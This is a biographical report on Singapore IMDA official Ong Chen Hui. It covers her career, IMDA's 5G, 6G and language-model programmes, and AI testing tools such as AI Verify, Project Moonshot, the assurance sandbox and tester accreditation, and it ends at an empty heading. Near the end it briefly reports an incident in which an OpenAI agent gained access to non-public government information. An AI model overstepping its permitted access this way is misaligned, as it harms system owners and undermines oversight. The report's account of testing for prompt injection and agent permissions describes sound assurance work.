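# Ong Chen Hui: career and role in Singapore's AI testing work

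## Education and career before IMDA

Ong Chen Hui is a computer scientist in Singapore. She is an assistant chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government body for the country's digital and media industries, and heads its Business and Technology Group. Before that she researched malicious software at DSO National Laboratories, a defence research organisation, and was a regional chief technology officer at the security company Trustwave. Biographies credit her with AI Verify, a toolkit for checking AI systems against governance principles.

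IMDA is a statutory board, a government agency that Parliament creates through a dedicated law. The government formed it in 2016 by merging the Infocomm Development Authority (IDA), which covered telecommunications and information technology, with the Media Development Authority, which covered broadcasting, film and publishing. IMDA licenses telecoms operators and broadcasters and enforces rules on them, and it also funds research and training to help the same industries grow. Many countries keep these two jobs apart. AI falls partly under IMDA's regulatory role. The technology event Asia Tech x Singapore lists building a "trusted data and AI ecosystem" under regulation in its biography of an IMDA leader who is also Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commissioner.

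### Education

Ong gives the fullest account of her education in *Dr ONG Chen Hui*, a first-person profile on the website of the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD). She lists a BSc with honours in electrical engineering and computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, an MSc in electrical engineering from Stanford University, and a PhD in computer science "under the Singapore-MIT Alliance", but does not give the year of any degree.

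The Alliance was a teaching and research partnership between the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the National University of Singapore (NUS) and Nanyang Technological University (NTU). Its doctoral students received a degree from NUS or NTU along with an Alliance certificate, according to *CS*, the Singapore–MIT Alliance's page for computer science applicants. The PhD took at least three years, with a full semester at MIT. Students also had to pass all the master's courses and one elective before or during their thesis work. One of the master's courses was in artificial intelligence (AI). It covered search, planning, deduction and machine learning, and applied them to web services. If the curriculum was the same in Ong's years, she studied AI formally long before she worked on AI testing.

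Her thesis was probably on robotics. A list of doctoral projects for 2003/2004 in the Singapore–MIT Alliance's MEBCS programme includes a student named Ong Chen Hui, with the topic "Robotic Mapping". In robotic mapping, a machine builds a map of its surroundings from sensor readings while unsure of its own position. The student's advisers were Leong Tze Yun in Singapore and Leslie Kaelbling, a specialist in robot learning and planning, at MIT. Only the name and the programme connect this student with the IMDA official, but the list has just six doctoral students in computer science, and a second Ong Chen Hui with an Alliance doctorate in the same field is unlikely. Ong's biographies do not name the university that awarded her doctorate, but it was more likely NUS, where Leong taught.

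Ong received her doctorate in 2005 at the earliest, unless the Singapore–MIT Alliance's count of computer science graduates is incomplete. The Alliance's *SMA-1 Programmes* reports that the computer science programme closed in June 2005 after five years. By then, 103 students had graduated with the taught master's degree and one with a research master's. The count lists no PhD graduates, and fourteen PhD students were still enrolled.

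Ong's profile also lists two professional certificates from Global Information Assurance Certification (GIAC), an examining body that grew out of the SANS Institute, an American security training company. The GIAC Reverse Engineering Malware (GREM) examination covers working out what a malicious program does by reading its machine code and running it in an isolated environment. The GIAC Certified Forensic Analyst (GCFA) examination covers recovering evidence from a computer's memory and disks after a break-in and reconstructing what the intruder did and when. Both certificates are for working analysts and must be renewed every few years. Ong gives no dates for hers, so the profile is evidence that she once had the training, but not that the certificates are current.

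### DSO National Laboratories

The state research agency A*STAR describes DSO as Singapore's national defence research and development organisation in *Mr Cheong Chee Hoo*, a biography of DSO's chief executive. DSO dates from 1972 and develops technology for the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces. Tham (2022), in *DSO REMAINS INDISPENSABLE TO SAF, CRUCIAL TO FOURTH SERVICE*, mentions secure communications, vehicles that navigate without prior maps, and AI that can withstand deception. Ong was a principal member of technical staff at DSO, a title for senior scientists and engineers. Her biographies do not describe her work there.

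Two conference papers fill some of that gap. Both list an author with her name at DSO, with the same e-mail address, and both are about malware, which she includes among her past work in the SUTD profile.

The earlier paper, *Active Malware Analysis using Stochastic Games* (Williamson, Varakantham and colleagues, 2012), addressed a weakness in automatic malware analysis. Ong was the last of its four authors; the other three worked at Singapore Management University. An analyst can study a malicious program statically, by reading its code, or dynamically, by running it and watching the effects. Malware writers hinder static analysis by scrambling the code. Most automatic dynamic tools of the time ran the program and kept a log, so they missed anything it did only in response to a user. For example, on a clean test machine, a program called BZub.ji installs a browser add-on and a second program,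 which then appears to do nothing. If an analysis agent imitates a person using Internet Explorer, a new file appears and keeps growing, and it contains some of the agent's fake data. This shows that the program steals data, which passive logging would not have revealed without human help.

Williamson and colleagues modelled this kind of probing as a game between the malware and the analysis agent. They represented the infected computer as a graph, in which each vertex is a state of some component, such as a Windows registry setting, and each edge is a change the malware can make. The malware moves along the edges, while the agent chooses certain end points of the graph at which to place "honey" (simulated user activity or planted data). The state of the game is the pair of positions held by the malware and the honey. The malware follows a fixed but unknown policy, which gives the probabilities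 of its next moves for each pair of positions, and the agent is rewarded for learning that policy.

The researchers started from an existing learning algorithm, RMax, which assumes that every untried action brings the highest possible reward, giving the agent a reason to try it. Once the agent has taken an action often enough in a given state, RMax replaces this assumption with the average of what the agent observed. The researchers added a faster method designed to reduce entropy, a measure of uncertainty, in the agent's beliefs about the malware. They then grouped malware samples by the learned behaviour, which produced more accurate groups than passive observation did.

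The later paper, *MalwareTextDB* (Lim, Muis and colleagues, 2017), presents a database for training software to read the long reports that security companies publish about malware. Ong was again the only author from DSO, this time with three researchers from SUTD. The team chose 39 reports from 2014 on "advanced persistent threats", a term for skilled groups, often state-backed, that stay inside a network for a long time. Annotators marked the words for each action, its performer and its target, and then linked them. They also tagged each action with one or more of 444 labels from MAEC, a standard vocabulary for what malware does. Of the 6,819 sentences in the reports, only 2,080 contained anything to mark.

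The task was hard for both people and software. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.36 between pairs of annotators who marked the same words. Lim and colleagues attributed this to complicated sentences, the large number of labels and the specialist knowledge required. They scored their models with F1, which combines the share of a model's picks that are right with the share of right answers it finds, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The better of two simple classifiers scored 63.2 at separating relevant sentences from irrelevant ones. A model that marked individual words scored 35.2 on average, and 40.3 when a classifier first filtered out the irrelevant sentences. Lim and colleagues kept the models simple on purpose because the database was their main contribution.

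Neither paper includes a breakdown of individual contributions, so Ong's share in them is uncertain. Lim and colleagues consulted cybersecurity researchers on which reports to use, and the idea of filtering sentences came from talks with specialists who were tired of sifting through long documents. Ong was the only author from a security laboratory, so she may well have been one of those specialists or have brought them in. Both projects applied machine learning to a security problem, so her research record in AI dates from at least 2012, ten years before IMDA released AI Verify.

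Ong told the magazine Tatler Singapore that she began her career in cybersecurity research and was at one point "the only woman in a lab of 29" (*A Seat at the Table*, Saini, 2025). She added that some of the difficulties had nothing to do with technical skill, and that the experience shaped how she leads. She did not name the laboratory, but it was probably DSO, the only research laboratory among the earlier employers in her biographies.

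### Trustwave

Ong moved from DSO to Trustwave as chief technology officer for Asia-Pacific and Japan. Trustwave sells security monitoring, testing and advice to organisations. It was then a subsidiary of Singtel, Singapore's largest telecoms company, which had bought it in 2015. The link mattered to Trustwave's plans for the region, and its head of global sales described it as a "massive opportunity" in an announcement of new regional managers. The announcement also included a forecast that the Asia-Pacific security market would grow from $17.2 billion in 2016 to $23.2 billion in 2020. Singtel has since sold Trustwave, which is now owned by LevelBlue, another security firm.

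The most detailed description of the job is in RSA Conference's *Ong Chen Hui*, a speaker biography for a large security industry event. Ong set the direction for new technologies in the business and oversaw the work on them. That work included consulting, the search for vulnerabilities, and the building of "minimum viable products", early versions with just enough in them to try out on customers. It covered four areas:

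- operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical equipment in places such as power stations and factories
- the use of telecoms companies' large data sets to detect attacks
- the security of cars
- the security of 5G mobile networks

She also represented Singtel at the World Economic Forum and in the Telco Security Alliance, in which telecoms operators cooperate on security, and sat on task forces for projects across the Singtel group. RSA Conference lists one of these projects as "5G CFP", which probably refers to the Call for Proposal in which IMDA chose the operators of Singapore's first nationwide 5G networks. If so, Ong helped prepare Singtel's bid to the agency she would soon join. Singtel was one of the winners in 2020.

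She must have worked at Trustwave some time between 2017, when the malware paper still listed her address at DSO, and 2021, when she held a senior post at IMDA. In the SUTD profile, she says her earlier work combined research with business development, sales, risk assessment, advice on security architecture, training and monitoring. She does not say which tasks she did for which employer, but the commercial ones fit Trustwave far better than a defence laboratory.

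### Gaps in the biographies

Five biographies of Ong name only Trustwave and DSO as her employers before IMDA, so they give no evidence that she worked at IDA, one of the bodies that merged to form IMDA. The biographies come from RSA Conference; the Singapore Conference on AI (*Chen Hui ONG*, 2025); Singapore International Cyber Week (*Speaker*); the OECD's page for a group of experts on computing and climate (*Ong Chen Hui*); and SPD, a Singapore charity for people with disabilities (*Dr Ong Chen Hui*).

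The absence of IDA from a short biography is weak evidence that Ong never worked there, because speakers leave jobs out. The 2017 paper provides stronger evidence about the merger. It lists DSO as her employer a year after IDA ceased to exist, so she cannot have moved directly from IDA to IMDA. She may have worked at IDA earlier, but no evidence suggests it.

The agreement among the five biographies is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they seem to share a source, most likely a text that Ong or her office sends to organisers. All five describe her earlier jobs in almost the same words, including the phrase "a Singtel company", and the SCAI and SPD texts are nearly identical throughout. Four of the five, and the SUTD profile, call her employer the "Infocomm and Media Development Authority", with an "and" that is not in its name. The SUTD profile is openly her own, written in the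 first person with her LinkedIn page as its reference.

Some of her career is documented outside these notes. The papers list her at DSO in 2012 and 2017, and the Alliance's list of projects supports her doctorate. The evidence for her Berkeley and Stanford degrees, her certificates and her Trustwave post comes from her or her office. There is no particular reason to doubt it, since false claims of this kind would be easy to expose.

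The larger difficulty is that, of the five biographies and the SUTD profile, only SCAI's is dated (26 April 2025). It credits Ong with more than 20 years in research and technology innovation, so she must have started by early 2005, when the Alliance's doctoral students in computer science had not yet graduated. The figure must therefore include her years as a doctoral student or a job she held before finishing. RSA Conference's undated page still lists her as a cluster director at IMDA, a rank below her current one.

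## Posts at IMDA, present responsibilities and board seats

### Chronology

Ong was working at IMDA by May 2021. That month ISA, an international society of automation engineers, listed her as a member of a new government panel on industrial cybersecurity and gave her post as cluster director for the Business and Technology (BizTech) Group. Her start date is unknown. If she did work on Singtel's 5G bid while at Trustwave, she probably moved to IMDA in 2020 or early 2021.

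BizTech was also new. *The buzz behind BizTech* (Navarro, 2021), an interview published on IMDA's website that September, called the group "newly-formed" and named Ong as its leader, so she may have been its first head. The group already had an office working on 5G by June, according to IMDA's *Drawing on design principles to build a 5G future* (2021). Ong's RSA Conference biography lists the same fields of work but gives her title as cluster director of technology development. "Technology Development" could be an earlier name for BizTech or for a part of it. The biography was probably written in December 2020 or later, because it mentions RIE2025, a five-year national research plan that the government launched that month.

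Ong became an assistant chief executive between late 2021 and 3 August 2022. Liew (2021), in *Dr Ong Chen Hui, Cluster Director, Biztech Group*, interviewed her under the old title for a year-end report and asked about her priorities for 2022. The earliest known use of the new title is in the programme for the *Digital Industry Summit at Mobile 360 APAC 2022*, which GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, held on 3 August. IMDA used the title on its own website in *ATxAI 2023*, for a conference on 7 June 2023. The promotion may have changed her rank more than her work, since she already led the whole group as a cluster director.

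She still held the post in late November 2026, when the Singapore Government Directory's *BizTech Group* page listed her as assistant chief executive. IMDA's page on the group, last updated on 20 November 2025, and a National University of Singapore (NUS) page from July 2026 also list her in that post.

### What BizTech does

BizTech is part of the side of IMDA that promotes industry. In 2021 it worked in three fields: AI and data, communications and connectivity, and "digital trust", which covers secure transactions and the protection of private data. Ong told Liew that her duties included coordinating university research in these fields and helping companies adopt the results. She also worked with companies and colleges to train specialists.

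Her list of technologies has since changed. Her SUTD profile adds 6G mobile networks, quantum-safe communications and "green ICT", meaning computing that does less harm to the environment. Her SICW biography, which probably dates from 2025, adds AI safety and no longer includes 5G.

The group has five units:

- **Labs**, under Clifton Phua, builds early versions of new tools. Phua told Technology Magazine (2026) that the unit designs them together with regulators, technology companies and the people who will use them.
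- **Business and Ecosystems**, under Lawrence Wee, deals with companies. In 2024 Singapore Government Directory's *Business and Ecosystems* listed several officials there for "industry engagements".
- **The Engineering Cluster**, under Koh Wee Sain, appears to be where most of the software work sits. Ong's profile names two products of her engineering teams: AI Verify and the National Speech Corpus, a collection of recorded speech.
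- **Tech Policy**, under Arisa Siong, has no published description on IMDA's page.
- **The Emerging Technologies Office**, under Lee Kwee Geak, has none either.

IMDA also lists managers for digital infrastructure technologies, advanced intelligent software systems and incubation. It does not show which unit they belong to.

### The division of work with Denise Wong

Although BizTech has a Tech Policy unit, IMDA's Data Innovation and Protection Group is responsible for AI governance policy. The group's head, Denise Wong, has the same rank as Ong. IMDA's list of senior managers in November 2025 showed both groups in the Digital Economy and Data Wing, under deputy chief executive Kiren Kumar.

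Since 1 April 2026, Wong has also been Commissioner of the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which enforces Singapore's data protection law. She oversees all its regulatory and enforcement decisions and leads its work abroad. She kept her IMDA post, where she is still in charge of data and AI governance policies, according to PDPC's *Ms Denise Wong Appointed as Commissioner of Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission* (2026).

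Asia Tech x Singapore's biography *Denise Wong* lists her as co-director of the Singapore AI Safety Institute, where she oversees policy, engineering and research and works with similar institutes abroad. It also lists her as co-chair of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. The biography dates from before April 2026, since it still calls her deputy commissioner of the PDPC. She may well still be co-director, but the PDPC's announcement does not mention the institute.

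Ong holds none of these posts, and she was not in charge of AI governance policy before Wong arrived. In June 2023, Yeong Zee Kin headed the Data Innovation and Protection Group. Yeong had led the development of the Model AI Governance Framework, Singapore's guidance for companies that use AI. IMDA's *Full name list of the SG100WIT List 2021* (2021) credits another official, Lee Wan Sie, with steering practical guidance on responsible AI. Ong helped turn the framework into tests, work that led to AI Verify.

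Broadly, Wong's group sets policy for how companies should use AI and data, while Ong's funds research and builds tools, but the two still overlap. Wong's duties include promoting the use of AI in industry, which BizTech also does. GSMA's 2022 biography of Ong lists AI governance among the fields in which she develops industry and research. Wong's work at the AI Safety Institute also involves the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre that Ong's biographies credit her with starting.

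### 5G and 6G

The 5G Innovation Programme was one of BizTech's first large projects. Ong told Navarro that IMDA had already set aside S$40 million in 2019 to explore uses of 5G in factories, ports and buildings. IMDA then added S$30 million to help companies adopt 5G and sell products based on it. Teng's *What's next in the world of wireless?* gives a lower figure for 2019, S$19 million, perhaps because that figure covers only trials and pilots.

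Ong told Liew that she wanted the S$30 million to produce lasting businesses, "not just pilots". The money was to help companies test applications and find a profitable model for them. Her team also planned to provide places for trials and to work with telecoms operators so that innovators could connect more easily. By October 2021 Singapore had set up four testbeds for uses including drone deliveries, autonomous vehicles and media production, according to GovInsider's *How Singapore is levelling up workplaces with 5G*.

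Ong described three early projects to Teng. In one, surgeons see a patient's scans projected onto the body during an operation. In another, shipyard engineers wear smart glasses that stream what they see to a command centre, so supervisors do not have to climb ships to inspect them. The third was a mixed-reality show set at Marina Bay, which IMDA was to produce with a film studio and a technology company.

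On 3 August 2022, the day Ong spoke at the GSMA summit, IMDA announced further partnerships in *Singapore strengthens its role as a 5G Regional Innovation Hub* (IMDA, 2022). Tomás (2022) reported in *Singapore's telecom regulator unveils new 5G projects* that one of them involved IMDA working with Keppel Offshore & Marine, the operator M1 and two technology companies on products for the maritime sector. In February 2023 a minister told Parliament that IMDA and Hyundai would put 100 mobile robots in a Singapore factory that makes cars to order. In *World's 1st built-to-order EV factory in S'pore among new projects awarded under*, Pek (2023) listed the project among the awards from the S$30 million fund.

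Ong called the early results encouraging, but these accounts mostly describe projects at or near their start and give no sales or productivity figures. They are good evidence that the programme attracted large companies, but they reveal little about whether the trials became the profitable businesses Ong wanted.

IMDA committed S$70 million to the Future Communications R&D Programme for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. Ong told Teng that the work is necessarily slow because each generation needs at least ten years of international negotiation and standard-setting. At the time of that interview, the programme had funded about 30 projects and helped pay for Southeast Asia's first 6G laboratory, at SUTD, where researchers and companies can test their work on shared equipment. IMDA and the National Research Foundation, a government funding body, also arranged joint research between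 SUTD and the University of Oulu in Finland.

### Digital trust and quantum-safe networks

The Digital Trust Centre and the National Quantum-Safe Network Plus programme both deal with data security. There is much less public detail on Ong's part in them, but Asia Tech x Singapore's *Dr Chen Hui Ong* credits her with launching both, along with the 5G, 6G and language-model programmes.

The Digital Trust Centre supports research into "trust technologies". In 2021 Ong said that BizTech would develop technologies that preserve privacy, so that people and businesses could keep making digital transactions with confidence. These technologies can, for example, let two companies analyse their combined customer data without either seeing the other's records.

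The quantum programme helps businesses use communications that a quantum computer could not break. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that now protects internet traffic. An attacker can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it once such a machine exists, so organisations with data that must stay secret for years have reason to change their systems early.

### The language-model programme

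IMDA, A*STAR and AI Singapore (the national AI programme) launched the National Multimodal LLM Programme on 4 December 2023. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns to interpret and produce language from very large amounts of text. A multimodal one also handles other kinds of input, in this case speech. The National Research Foundation provided S$70 million over two years, separate from the S$70 million for 6G.

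Ong argued for the programme mainly on economic grounds. She called language "an essential enabler for collaboration" in A*STAR's *Singapore pioneers S$70m flagship AI initiative* (2023). She expected investment in talent and in models for regional languages to help companies work together across borders and lead to more AI innovation in Southeast Asia.

The announcement also gave cultural and strategic reasons for Singapore to be able to build its own models, including ones that could follow speakers who switch between languages in a conversation. Most large language models came from Western countries, whose values and norms differ from the region's.

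When the programme began, AI Singapore had already built early versions of SEA-LION, an open-source model for Southeast Asian languages that was smaller and cheaper to run than the leading models of the time. The programme was to enlarge it to between 30 and 50 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and to add speech with the help of A*STAR's research. It later supported a second family of models, MERaLiON, as well. Ong's biographies credit her with launching the programme but not with developing either family.

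In February 2026 the MP He Ting Ru asked the government whether the programme had met its objectives, how it measured progress and whether the benefits were on track. In a written answer on 24 February, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) said that scientists and engineers in Singapore had learned through the work to build models, produce data sets and adapt models to the region. It added that the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the Indonesian technology company GoTo had built applications with the models. The development teams were also working with Google Research and Microsoft Singapore.

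MDDI called these outcomes "in line with" the national AI strategy but gave none of the performance measures He had asked for. Its examples, especially GoTo's use of the models, fit Ong's hope for cooperation across borders, but two named users are weak evidence of a wider effect on industry. In its answer, MDDI did not mention the programme's third aim, a better understanding of how language models work and further research on AI governance.

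### Outside seats

For three of Ong's six seats, the body concerned has a current page listing her, which is the best evidence that she still holds the seat. For the other three, the latest dated evidence is the biography that SCAI published on 26 April 2025. Her biographies reuse the same text, so some of their entries may be out of date.

| Seat | Dated evidence | Confirmed as current? |
|---|---|---|
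| Technology Advisory Panel, SPD (disability charity) | SPD, November 2026 | Yes |
| Management board, NUS AI Institute | NUS, July 2026 | Yes, as of July 2026 |
| Expert Group on Compute & Climate, OECD | OECD, December 2025 | Yes, as of December 2025 |
| Chair, SG Women in Tech | Liew, 2021; SCAI, April 2025 | Not since April 2025 |
| Executive committee, Association of Information Security Professionals | GSMA, August 2022; SCAI, April 2025 | Not since April 2025 |
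| Operational Technology Cybersecurity Expert Panel, Cyber Security Agency | ISA, May 2021; SCAI, April 2025 | No; the agency has since appointed a new panel |

The NUS seat is the closest to her work on AI. NUS's *Management Board* lists seven people: a deputy president of the university as chair, four deans, a director from Microsoft and Ong, who is the only government official. She is also listed as a government member at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

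Her place on the Cyber Security Agency's panel is the most doubtful. The agency set up the panel in May 2021 to advise on the security of operational technology, an area Ong had covered at Trustwave. It had eleven members with two-year terms, according to the agency's *Establishment of Operational Technology Cybersecurity Expert Panel* (2021). Members meet once a year, recommend good practice and hold private workshops with the teams that respond to attacks. If the April 2025 biography was accurate, Ong had by then served beyond her first term. In July 2025 the agency's chief executive announced a new panel with six returning members and two new ones, but did not name them (Koh, *Welcome Remarks by Mr David Koh, Chief Executive of CSA*, 2025).

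Ong's role as chairman of SG Women in Tech is probably part of her job at IMDA rather than an outside post, since IMDA's 2021 list of 100 women in technology gives her position as "Chairman, SG Women in Tech, IMDA". The initiative runs mentoring across companies and encourages girls to consider careers in technology. In 2021 it started a pledge for companies to support women in the field, and more than 50 had signed by the end of that year. Ong was one of the 100 women on the list, which the initiative produces with the Singapore Computer Society. Her biographies present this as an honour, but it carries less weight because she chaired the initiative.

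Ong was already a mentor in the Association of Information Security Professionals' Ladies in Cyber programme in 2021, a year before the first dated evidence that she sat on the association's executive committee. SICW's biography lists her as chair of the AI Verify Foundation and mentions "the technical boards of non-profits" without naming them, but it leaves out the association, SG Women in Tech and the Cyber Security Agency's panel. She may have given up some of these roles, or the organisers may have wanted a shorter text.

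## Her part in AI Verify and the AI Verify Foundation

AI Verify grew out of a project that Ong described to Liew in 2021 as one of her most impactful that year. She wanted to "crystallise" the written principles of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework into a testing framework, so that a company could give customers and others "verifiable proof that the AI functions as claimed". Her team was then building a first version, which she wanted to stress-test to make sure companies could apply it easily.

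This kind of proof depends on what a company claims. If a bank claims that its model predicts loan defaults correctly 70% of the time, a test can confirm that figure without showing whether 70% is good enough.

### How AI Verify works

AI Verify consists of a testing framework, which is a set of checklists, and a software toolkit. The framework covers 11 principles, including transparency, safety, fairness and human oversight. Each principle has a desired outcome, the processes that should lead to it, and the evidence a company should keep. For example, one transparency check in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* is whether a company has an in-house policy on what to tell consumers about an AI system, and the evidence is the policy document.

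The toolkit combines these checklists with tests on the AI model. According to AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*, the procedure starts from the report the user wants to end up with:

1. The user picks a report template or designs a report page by page. This choice determines which tests and checks are necessary.
2. The user loads the model as a file, along with test data and any settings the tests need.
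3. The toolkit runs "black-box" tests, which examine what the model does with the data but not its inner workings.
4. The company fills in the process checklists.
5. The toolkit puts the results into a report that the company can share.

The standard templates include technical tests for three principles: explainability, fairness and robustness. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) shows all three on an invented company's model for predicting which loan applicants will default. The explainability test ranks a model's inputs by their influence on its predictions, and this model has eight, including income, loan amount, gender and race. The fairness test compares error rates between groups, in this case by gender, and the largest gap was 4 percentage points. The robustness test measures accuracy again after altering the data, and it fell from 50% to 26%.

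The invented company also answered "no" to 29 of the 85 process checks, answered "yes" to 32 and marked 24 as not applicable. The toolkit still produced a report with recommendations for improvement. The summary page lists all three technical tests as "successfully run", which means only that they finished. AI Verify has no pass mark, so a company can truthfully say it has a report even if the results are poor.

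Another weakness of the process checks is that a company could get a "yes" for a policy its staff ignore. A "yes" means that documentary evidence exists, and companies may assess themselves, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023). Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for digital development, called AI Verify "by no means a perfect tool" in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence*, but argued that it at least gives people who worry about AI something to do about it.

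### From the 2022 pilot to Project Moonshot

IMDA and the PDPC released AI Verify on 25 May 2022 for an international pilot. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* lists developing benchmarks with companies and other outside partners as one aim. More than 50 companies showed interest, including IBM, Dell, Hitachi and UBS, according to the Chinese text of the Foundation's launch announcement, PR Newswire's *新加坡成立AI Verify基金會* (2023). In June 2023 IMDA made the code open source, and Teo launched the AI Verify Foundation to develop it further with outside contributors.

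At that point, the toolkit supported models that learn from labelled examples, such as past loans marked as repaid or unpaid. It did not cover chatbots or other generative AI. Ong had been interested in these systems before ChatGPT existed. In 2021, she told Liew that she wanted to "move past the hype" about models such as GPT-3 and study their capabilities and problems.

IMDA and the Foundation turned to generative AI in October 2023 with the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, in which companies worked through specific uses of the technology to find gaps in the available tests. Tests for particular fields and cultures were especially underdeveloped, according to Marketing-Interactive's *IMDA launches experimental AI platform to reveal cultural gaps in current landscape*.

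Project Moonshot, a toolkit for applications built on large language models, followed in 2024. AI Verify Foundation's *AIV PM Primer* (2024) lists two main functions. The toolkit runs benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that measure a model's safety and abilities. It also automates red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or unintended answers. Like AI Verify, it produces a standard report. Thomas Tay of IMDA demonstrated it on 31 May 2024 at ATxAI, the agency's AI conference. He presented it as a way for companies to choose a language model and test what they build on it, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence (ATxAI) 2024* (2024).

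### Credit for the tools

Ong's biographies differ on what she did for these tools. According to the SICW biography, she "developed" both AI Verify and Project Moonshot. The SCAI biography makes the weaker claim that she "launched" AI Verify. In her SUTD profile, Ong says she leads the engineering teams that develop products such as AI Verify.

Other people at IMDA are also credited with this work. The speaker biographies in IMDA's *ATxAI* (2024) describe Tay, an assistant director in Ong's group, as "responsible for the development of the AI Verify Toolkit", and also describe Ong as developing it. Seok Min Lim, who leads IMDA's technical research team, has worked on testing for both AI Verify and Project Moonshot, according to *Speaker Details*, the programme of a workshop on language models.

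The Foundation's own history credits the 2022 release to IMDA and the PDPC. It also lists twelve organisations that IMDA consulted, including Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines.

These accounts are consistent if "developed" means that Ong directed the work. She led BizTech when it built the first version, and her 2021 interview shows that she was closely involved in the idea behind it. There is no evidence that she wrote the code or designed particular tests, and officials of her rank usually don't. The SUTD wording is the most precise of the three and probably the most accurate.

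### Tests on real applications

Benchmarks measure a language model's general performance, but a hospital or bank needs to know whether its own application works. IMDA and the Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to develop common practices for testing such applications. The pilot matched organisations that used generative AI with specialist testing companies. Siew (2025) reported in *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections* that Changi General Hospital, for example, checked how well an AI system summarised medical reports, and that the Taiwanese company Mind-Interview tested a recruitment tool for bias and privacy.

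One finding was that the risks depend heavily on the industry, language, culture and organisation. This makes it hard to decide what to test, and IMDA recommended involving subject experts throughout an application's life, according to TechNode Global. Human experts were also essential at every stage of testing, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. Shameek Kundu, then the Foundation's executive director, told The Straits Times that the technology was "not good enough for us to blindly trust". The lessons went into a "starter kit", a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on language models.

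A permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, replaced the pilot on 7 July 2025. It expanded the pilot's scope to include AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and the risks of data leakage and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads.

By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). This total appears to include the pilot, because Roy Choudhury (2026), in *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*, starts the count of 30 in February 2025. The latest group had 13 projects, which leaves 17 for the pilot and any other early tests. The 13 included a chatbot that gives emotional support to children, a legal research tool, and a Thai bank group's assistant that had to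 handle Thai written in Roman letters.

Thirty applications in 15 months is a small number, and their owners volunteered them. The results are useful for working out how to test generative AI, but they are weak evidence of how safe generative AI applications are in general.

### Accreditation of testing companies

Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026. It accredits testing firms because companies have little way of knowing which ones are competent. The Foundation planned to open the programme in the third quarter, and it is now running. On 14 October IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Asenion, which had also shown interest in May, was not among them.

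The Foundation checks a firm's technical competence, track record, finances and capacity to do the work. It charges no fee, and accreditation lasts a year. Ng said each firm receives recognition for specific kinds of testing, not for every type of AI system, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026).

A test by an accredited firm does not guarantee that a system is safe. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns that a test covers only an agreed set of risks at one point in time, not later updates to the system. The company that uses the system is still responsible for any remaining risk.

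On the same day, Ng announced a second starter kit, for AI agents. Testers using it examine an agent's final output and also which tools it used, what information it read and whether it stayed within its permissions. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, linked the kit to a series of incidents that year, including one in which an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public information in an Australian government system.

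Siew, Roy Choudhury, AsiaOne and Chee do not mention Ong in their reports on the sandbox, the accreditation programme and the agent kit. She may have influenced these three projects as chair of the Foundation, but the extent of her influence depends on what the chair does.

### The Foundation's governance

The AI Verify Foundation is a not-for-profit company that IMDA fully owns. Companies can join as premier or general members. The seven original premier members were IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company set up by the state investor Temasek. More than 60 general members joined at the launch, including Meta, Adobe and Singapore Airlines.

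Under the AI Verify Foundation's membership charter, premier members have a formal say through a governing committee. Each appoints one representative, who has one vote. The committee advises on the Foundation's strategy and sets the direction for its product development. It can make decisions at a meeting only when at least two-thirds of the premier members' representatives are present. It can also decide by electronic vote without a meeting, which requires a majority of all the committee's representatives. Its meetings are confidential unless it decides otherwise.

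The representatives also elect a chair, who can appoint extra members without votes and has a casting vote if the committee cannot resolve a tie. The charter gives ordinary votes only to the premier members' representatives, so a chair who is not also a representative would vote only to break ties. With seven representatives, a tie could happen only if someone was absent or abstained, so the chair's influence probably comes more from running the meetings and choosing the extra members than from voting.

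IMDA has more power than its one vote among seven on the original committee suggests. Under the charter, premier and general members are only contractual partners of the Foundation, with none of the rights that company law gives to a company's members. Those rights presumably belong to IMDA as the owner, so the technology companies can steer the Foundation's products but cannot take control of it.

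### Ong as chair

SICW's biography, probably from 2025, lists Ong as "Chair of AI Verify Foundation" but doesn't give a start date or specify which body she chairs. It is most likely the governing committee, since that is the only body with a chair in the charter. If so, the premier members elected her. But the Foundation must also have a board of directors, and its chair could use the same title. IMDA would probably have chosen that person.

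She may have become chair after May 2024. Her biography for that month's Asia Tech x Singapore conference lists her role at SG Women in Tech but not her role at the Foundation. This is weak evidence, because her biographies often leave out posts. There is no confirmation that she was still chair in 2026.

The executive director, who manages the Foundation, has changed more recently. Kundu held the post in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Shameek Kundu* (2025). He had worked for an AI testing start-up and, before that, as chief data officer of Standard Chartered Bank. By May 2026 Lee Wan Sie had succeeded him, according to OECD's *Wan Sie Lee*. She is also IMDA's cluster director for AI governance and safety and head of policy at Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to the same page. If Ong is still chair, IMDA officials hold both of the Foundation's leading posts.

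### Independence

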